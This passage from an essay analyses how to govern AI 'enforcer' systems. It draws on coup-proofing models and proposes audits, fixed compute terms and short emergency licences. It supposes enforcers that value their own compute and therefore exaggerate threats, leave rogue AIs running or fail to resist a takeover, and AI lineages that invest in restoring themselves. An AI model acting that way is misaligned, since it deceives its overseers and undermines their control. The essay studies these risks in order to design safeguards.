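Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation. People restore an aligned copy with probability s, which must be above one half, and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. The AI's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what humans can do, is a. A negative result means no alignment at all, and a result above 1 means full alignment. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, the formula gives:

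| Accuracy of human support (s) | AI cannot restore itself | AI has a tenth of humans' capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

Depending on people to restore them gives AI systems no reason to help if people restore all systems alike. Even if people can tell perfectly which systems helped, the incentive fails once the AI's capacity to restore itself exceeds about a fifth of humans' capacity. Letting enforcers keep captured compute would raise the AI's capacity, since they could use the compute to rebuild after a shutdown.

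Regular funding works better than rescue. If people also reward aligned systems in ordinary times, selection favours full alignment once the reward, multiplied by 2s − 1, is at least c. At 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a system's normal output would be enough in this example. This is a good reason to base budget votes on audited conduct and to spend money on the audits.

Lo and Zhao then show that the arrangement can decay if an AI lineage invests in its own recovery. When that investment protects the lineage better than helping humans does, selection abruptly switches to favoring the investment, so the aligned share may fall too quickly to give a warning. Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology, because a fixed amount of human help has to cover more systems. In the example with perfect accuracy, doubling the AI population would cut the aligned share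 from 10% to less than 1%.

People may also stop making the effort to judge accurately which systems deserve support, since everyone enjoys the benefits whether or not they contribute. If those who make the effort gain nothing extra, selection in the model eliminates them. Even if they do gain something, the practice survives only when enough people already follow it. With the figures above and an AI that cannot restore itself, alignment appears only if more than 71% of people judge systems, and do so perfectly. This decline takes human generations in the model, but a company could cut its audit budget in a single year while its neighbours continued to enjoy the protection. Public funding, or a levy on everyone the enforcers protect, would reduce the temptation to make such cuts.

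The model is not about enforcers and its parameters are illustrative, so it is better evidence for which conditions matter than for where the thresholds lie.

### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists have studied a similar problem with armies. An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to take it over, but one too weak for a coup may lose to an enemy. Similarly, a computing budget small enough to keep enforcers harmless could leave them unable to stop a capable rogue AI.

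In a 2010 model by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, a government that can make believable promises about pay gives soldiers enough to make a coup unattractive and can afford a strong army. Without such promises, it has to keep the army small or live with the risk of a coup.

Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni published another model the same year, in which a ruling elite builds an army to repress the population. If democracy follows, the new government has an incentive to shrink the army and cannot convincingly promise not to, so the soldiers may seize power first. A foreign threat can make the promise believable, because the government will still need the army.

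People want to be free to cut the enforcers' compute at any vote, but in these models that freedom makes any promise of future compute worthless. Fixed terms are a partial compromise, because the owner can guarantee the compute until the term ends. This matters only if an enforcer cares about its future resources, as one that had drifted towards pursuing its own spread would. There is no evidence that the security products of 2026 care about theirs.

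McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that, contrary to the usual reasoning, a stronger enemy makes a coup less attractive, because an army that overthrows the government must then defeat the enemy itself. Suppose that soldiers value power at twice their present position and that a coup would succeed 60% of the time. In peacetime a coup is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, against 1 for staying loyal. If an enemy attacks, and the army would win 80% of the time if loyal but only 50% of the time after a coup, loyalty is worth 0.8 and a coup 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. These figures are invented, but McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely during wars and crises. In their model, trouble comes mainly when rulers and soldiers disagree about how serious the threat is.

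For AI enforcers, the argument depends on whether a rogue AI is their enemy. Paine (2022) points out that soldiers can also betray a ruler by declining to fight, and that competent armies often survive a change of regime. An enforcer that expected to keep running under a victorious rogue AI would have little reason to resist it, however large the threat. Human control of the enforcers' computing budget helps here only if the rogue AI could not supply the compute instead.

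### Budgets in an emergency

During an outbreak of rogue AI, people would raise the enforcers' budget quickly and with the least scrutiny. The enforcers would also be the main source of information about the outbreak, so Niskanen's problem would be at its worst. If McMahon and Slantchev are right, the most dangerous time may come after the threat has faded, when an enlarged fleet is about to lose its extra compute. An enforcer that valued its compute would have a reason to exaggerate the remaining danger, or to leave a few rogue AIs running.

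Temporary increases also add up. If each emergency doubles the budget and people later withdraw only half the increase, the budget grows by 50% each time and is 7.6 times its original size after five emergencies.

Legislatures can reverse emergency tax increases. In 1816, after the Napoleonic Wars, British ministers needed a new vote to keep the wartime income tax, and the House of Commons voted it down. Emergency compute could work the same way if it ran on separate chips with licences of a week or two, up to a ceiling that people had set before the emergency. Before signing each extension, the keyholders would need information from a source other than the enforcers, such as reports from hosting companies. When the licences lapsed, the chips would return to whoever had lent them.
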